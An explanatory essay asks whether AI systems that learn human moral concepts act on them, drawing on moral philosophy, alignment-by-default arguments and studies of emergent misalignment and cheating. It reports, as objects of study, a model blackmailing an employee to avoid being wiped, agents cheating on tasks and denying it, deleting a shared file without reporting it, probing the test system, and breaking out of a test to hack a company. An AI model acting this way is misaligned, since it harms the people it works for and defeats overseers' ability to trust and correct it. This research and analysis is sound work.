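Many people think bullfighting is obviously cruel, and many of its fans think it isn't. They may share the same concept of cruelty and disagree about bulls, or they may have slightly different concepts. Davidson would say that nothing forces us to choose between these explanations. A language model has learned from both sides and could probably argue convincingly for either.

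The model's predictions depend on the population, which Kierans and colleagues write as π, so it would be misleading to ask whether the model has *the* human concept of cruelty. We have to ask which population its predictions reflect when nobody specifies one. The studies of language and of Reddit quarrels suggest that the models they tested were closest to English speakers and to views that nearly everyone on the forum shared.

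Naming a population in the prompt isn't enough to make a language model judge as that population does. Russo and colleagues told models to answer as a forum member of a certain age and gender, and in another version added a political leaning. Neither version brought the models' verdicts closer to people's than those of the best models without such instructions. Telling the models which values people raise worked much better. This may be because people of the same age and gender disagree about morality nearly as much as people in general do.

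The same difficulty affects anyone who looks inside a model for moral concepts, because somebody has to label the examples. A probe trained on a bullfighting fan's list of cruel acts would test for the fan's concept of cruelty. An animal-rights campaigner's list would produce a different probe, and both might work on the same model.

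## Does a system that has learned human values act on them?

A network that gets every sum right on a 113-hour clock has done everything its makers wanted. But a perfect score on a test of moral judgements doesn't show that a system will act on them, because it can predict what people will condemn and then do it anyway. To win a widow's trust, a confidence trickster has to know, perhaps better than her children do, what she would find honest or suspicious.

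An accountant who embezzles has to add as well as an honest one, or the false accounts won't balance. We would say this accountant understands arithmetic but lacks honesty. We mostly want moral concepts to guide what someone does, but a system might use the concept of cruelty as well as any human without caring whether an act is cruel.

### The amoralist

Philosophers have long argued about whether a person could accept that an act is wrong but not be moved at all to avoid it. In *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), David Brink defended the possibility of such a person, known as an amoralist. An amoralist who found a wallet might agree that keeping it would be wrong, and then keep it without any reluctance.

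Motivational internalists think that anyone who judges an act wrong must have some motivation to avoid it, though greed or fear may be stronger. They therefore deny that there could be an amoralist, someone who makes moral judgments but isn't motivated by them. Externalists think that the motivation comes from something else about the person, such as a desire to be good, which an amoralist lacks.

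Hare defended internalism by suggesting that people who seem to be amoralists use "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. This fits a language model well, because the model needs only that sense of the word to estimate how likely a population is to condemn an act.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith used the way good people change their minds to argue for a form of internalism. Suppose a woman has always voted for one party on moral grounds, and a friend persuades her that the other party deserves her vote. If she is a good person, she will now want to vote for the other party. An externalist has to say that she wanted all along to do whatever was right, and has just learned what that is. Smith objected that this makes her care about rightness itself instead of the people her vote will affect. But wanting to do the right thing seems a respectable motive,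 and someone who doesn't yet know what is right may have little else to go on.

Externalists can also cite real cases, such as severe depression, which can leave someone's moral beliefs intact but take away the will to act on them. Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that some patients with damage to part of the front of the brain make normal moral judgements but lack the usual motivation. Critics have questioned whether these patients still mean what they say. Many internalists now claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are rational or psychologically normal, which gives little reason to expect that a machine would act on its moral judgements.

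Internalists and externalists can agree that a system could predict our moral judgements and be unmoved by them. An internalist would say that the system hadn't made a moral judgement, and an externalist would say that it had made one and didn't care. Which of them is right makes no difference to our safety in this case. The dispute matters more for a machine that reaches its own moral conclusions, because if the strongest form of internalism is true, a machine that sincerely concluded it ought not to deceive us would have at least some motive not to.

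### Could a superintelligence want only paperclips?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more broadly in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a mind pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His best-known example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would learn a lot about human values, since humans might try to stop it, but it would take those values into account only when planning, without adopting them.

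Ordinary software makes the thesis plausible. A program that finds the fastest route for an ambulance can do the same for a burglar. AlphaZero became good at chess because its training rewarded winning. If its designers had reversed the reward, the same method would have taught it to get itself checkmated, and it would still have had to learn a lot about how the pieces work together.

Bostrom said "almost" because there are exceptions. A mind too simple to represent human welfare couldn't aim at it, and a highly intelligent mind whose main goal was to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

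Moral realists such as Parfit might object that a superintelligence would discover what really matters, along with everything else, and that any rational being would then care about it. Bostrom answered that a mind could lack this kind of rationality and still be extremely good at getting what it wants. For example, the man Parfit imagined, who doesn't mind agony if it falls on a Tuesday, may be irrational but could still be a very good engineer.

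Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that this answer conflicts with the usual account of how a superintelligence could overpower us. That account assumes the machine can think about anything, but the explanation of why it would keep making paperclips assumes it never thinks critically about its goal. These assumptions don't obviously conflict, though. A machine could examine its goal at length and reject every alternative because each would lead to fewer paperclips. Similarly, parents who learn that natural selection explains their love for their children don't usually stop loving them.

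A more practical objection is that the thesis is about what is possible and is little help in predicting what is likely. Engineers train minds rather than picking them at random, and today's language models all start from human writing. A strange goal also needn't lead to disaster. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that AIs with alien motivations could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. So we need to know how training gives a system its aims.

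### Alignment by default

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) describes how a system might come to pursue human values without anyone working out how to make it do so. It argues that people's values affect what they do, so any system that predicts people well must contain information about their values. But that information may be impossible to find. For example, a simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all the trees, but no part of it would be labelled "tree". People's values would be hidden in the same way in a simulation of every molecule in a city.

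Real networks can't track every molecule, so they have to summarise. Researchers have found units and directions in image networks that respond to trees, although nobody had taught those networks what a tree was. Wentworth likewise expected something simple inside a network to represent what humans want. In the essay, Wentworth put the chance of this at about 70 per cent, but later applied that figure only to the things people care about.

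The next step is to link the system's behaviour to this concept. Developers collect ratings of what the system does and train it to get better ones. A system that already represents what people value can quickly get good ratings by relying on that representation, and training strengthens whatever earns them. Because the ratings are themselves a stand-in for our values, a system that uses its concept of our values to predict them is using what Wentworth calls "a proxy for our proxy".

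Wentworth gave this step only a 10 to 20 per cent chance, even if the system has the concept of human values. Multiplying by the 70 per cent chance that it has the concept gives 7 to 14 per cent. The essay's overall estimate was about 10 per cent, or perhaps half that in the long run, when AI systems design their own successors. Wentworth still thought the idea deserved attention, because a system that got this far would be pursuing roughly the right thing. A system that had learned only to look good might build a successor that was even better at looking good.

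### When approval and safety come apart

The second step is so doubtful because ratings measure what the graders approve of, and a system that predicts people well will probably have a concept of that approval too. Wentworth thought training would settle on human values only if the ratings were accurate enough to indicate those values but too noisy to show how the graders' approval differs from them. There may be no ratings that meet both conditions.

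Suppose a company trains a system to review bridge designs. Graders approve or reject each review, and they press the wrong button 10 per cent of the time. Another 2 per cent of the designs have a hidden flaw that no grader can see, so the graders want the reviews of those designs to say that the bridge is safe. A system that aims at safe bridges and one that aims at approval would write the same reviews for the other 98 per cent.

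After 100 designs, only about two cases in training have favoured one aim over the other, and the graders' mistakes could easily hide the difference. After 100,000 designs, there have been about 2,000 such cases, and the graders rewarded the reassuring review in about 1,800 of them. By then, training has pushed the system fairly hard towards seeking approval.

If an engineer submits a bridge design with a weak joint that no grader would have noticed, the first system warns the engineer, while the second calls the bridge safe, even though it may represent the weakness just as accurately. The second system still has the concept of a safe bridge, which helps it predict what graders will object to, but it doesn't aim at safety.

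A defender of alignment by default could reply that the system may have settled on safety early and that training will change it little once it gets nearly everything right. The company could also plant known flaws and hire better graders. These measures would help, but graders will probably miss a growing share of flaws as systems take on work that people can't check. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones.

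Wentworth thought the most likely failure would come from the developers' own choices. If they try many kinds of training and keep the systems that seem to behave well, they are selecting for the appearance of good behavior. Some readers of the essay worried more that training would produce a system with a goal of its own, which would behave well only until it could safely stop. Another reader commented that classic arguments such as the orthogonality thesis show why a gap between a system's goals and ours could be catastrophic, but not why there would be a gap. Either of the two failures above could explain such a gap.

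### What bad code taught a language model

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated areas. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gives people computer code with security holes without telling them. The examples contained no discussion of morality. Afterwards, the model's answers on unrelated subjects sometimes included dangerous advice or claims that AIs should enslave humans. On a set of questions the team selected, it gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. The team called this emergent misalignment.

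They also trained a model on the same sort of code, but in these examples people asked for insecure code because they needed it for a class on security. The bad behaviour hardly spread, so the code by itself didn't cause the spread seen in the first model. That model seems to have learned that the assistant in its examples was wronging people who trusted it, which is close to a moral concept.

Other researchers looked for the cause inside the models. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues trained copies of a Qwen model on different kinds of harmful advice, including bad medical and risky financial advice. They compared one copy's internal activity during bad and good answers and found a direction associated with misalignment. Removing this direction from copies trained on other kinds of bad advice made them behave much better. A team at OpenAI found a pattern in GPT-4o that produced bad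 behaviour when strengthened and reduced it when weakened. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters.

A shared direction would explain why the behaviour spread. If a model already has a direction for bad conduct, a fairly small change is enough to make it behave worse in general. Making it treacherous only on coding tasks may take a more complicated change, so training doesn't produce that change unless the examples require it.

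These experiments are the best evidence that something like a moral concept can steer a model's behaviour, because researchers changed the representation and the behaviour changed with it. But the concept may be *villain*, a kind of character common in human stories, rather than *wrong*. A villain needs to know what harms people as much as a saint does, so a model that has the concept may use it to do harm. A few thousand examples were enough to turn a helpful model partly into a villain, though according to the OpenAI team, a few hundred good examples could turn it back.

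### Training a model to give reasons

OpenAI has described such findings as evidence that behaviour generalises, "albeit towards misalignment". Developers would like good behaviour to generalise as easily. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether good behaviour generalises in older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model.

Researchers have tested models in fictional situations where they could achieve a goal by doing something wrong. In one test, a model handling a company's email learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it, and that Kyle is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. In its reasoning, one model called this "an ethical gray area" and noted that it could count as blackmail, but went ahead because being wiped would stop it from pursuing its goal. That model could apply the concept of blackmail to its own plan and still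 carry the plan out.

Across three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much of this material.

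The team then tried examples in which a person, not the AI, faces a dilemma and asks Claude for advice. These worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and without this step the rate was 19 per cent.

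Training on advice to other people seems to have strengthened a connection between ethical reasons and the model's own conduct, since such advice probably didn't teach it a trick for passing the tests. The model trained on advice also did better in a separate audit of its behaviour, while training on test-like situations improved the test scores but made little difference to the audits. In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

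But the model may connect these values to a character called Claude. The original model misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had another name. Even after training on the constitution, models answered "what do you think" differently from questions about what Claude believed. Kutasov and colleagues also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if the rest of its training rewards cheating.

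### Why good behaviour often fails to spread

Other attempts have had mixed results. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about how they were meant to behave before training them on examples. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values if they had started with different documents. The same good behaviour can therefore fit more than one concept, as the safe-bridge reviews did.

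OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that whether a model was trained on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs made little difference to how it acted in realistic conversations and tasks. The documents about badly behaved AIs did make the model worse in situations close to those they described, but that effect tended to disappear once the model had also learned to reason through problems. Anthropic's team used different documents and models, so the two results don't contradict each other, but together they make it harder to count on such training in a new system.

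Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a summary of experience rather than an experimental result, though Anthropic has good reason to wish it were false. It also doesn't explain the failures. A model might fail in a new situation because it doesn't recognise the situation as a moral one, or because it recognises this but doesn't act on it.

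Gao and Wolitzky (2026), in *Training for Alignment*, mathematically model when training on some tasks should carry over to others. Suppose an assistant overrates every essay by 10 points, and its trainers can correct it on only half the kinds of essay. In a simple version of the model, the assistant marks those kinds as it was taught, and marks the rest halfway between its old habit and the new lesson. If the trainers teach it to give accurate marks, it still overrates the other essays by 5 points. If they teach it to mark 2 points too low, it overrates the others by only 4. Overcorrecting is better overall because it lowers the average squared error from (0² + 5²)/2, or 12.5, to (2² + 4²)/2, or 10.

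This works only because the assistant has a single habit that covers every essay. If it can have a separate habit for each kind, training on one half need not affect how it handles the other. Gao and Wolitzky find that the benefit in untrained situations disappears when a learner's bias can take any form. This is Goodman's problem about emeralds applied to conduct. If a model's honesty comes from one concept of honesty, training can shape its behavior in situations nobody has thought of, whereas if it comes from thousands of separate habits, somebody has to think of each one.

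### How often do models cheat?

Cheating is a convenient test of whether models act on a rule they have learned, because human writing is full of complaints about it and even children understand it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record that the security company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these tasks, in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

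The table shows some of the results. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, reported the figures for Claude and Grok.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

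All these models learned from vast amounts of human writing, so it is very unlikely that Gemini 3.8 Flash had no concept of cheating while Gemini 4 Neon did. The differences probably come mostly from how the developers trained the models afterwards. But the rates measure only conduct. Researchers could separate having the concept from acting on it by showing each model a record of its own run and asking whether the agent in it had cheated. A model that cheated and answered yes would be like the amoralist, while one that cheated and answered no might have misunderstood the task.

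*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) came closer to separating them by telling models the rule. It tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises, each of which required breaking into a practice system to find a hidden code. Without any warning, models cheated in 33 per cent of runs, for example by looking up published solutions. The strictest instructions listed the forbidden methods and said that cheating meant automatic failure. Under these instructions, most models cheated much less and the overall rate fell to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed some exercises by cheating. Four models cheated more under some of the instructions than with no warning. Some cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the system that ran the test.

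*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five of the leading models it tested on similar tasks. Most of the models didn't admit it when asked. A person who denies cheating probably knows it was wrong. The same may be true of a model, or it may deny cheating because denials usually follow such questions in human writing.

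Deleting a file is a small matter, but *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) passes on a warning that such a model may behave worse when more is at stake. There is some evidence for this. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers. InternetUA also mentions an Anthropic study from August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. That looks like emergent misalignment with a more ordinary cause than training on insecure code.

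A system that rarely cheats in one setting may cheat often in another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate get away with it. Most agents copied the teammate's cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. On a new problem, with no teammate's work to copy, 70 per cent of the agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that hadn't. Seeing one cheat is unlikely to have taught the agents what cheating is, but it may have taught them that cheating would be tolerated.
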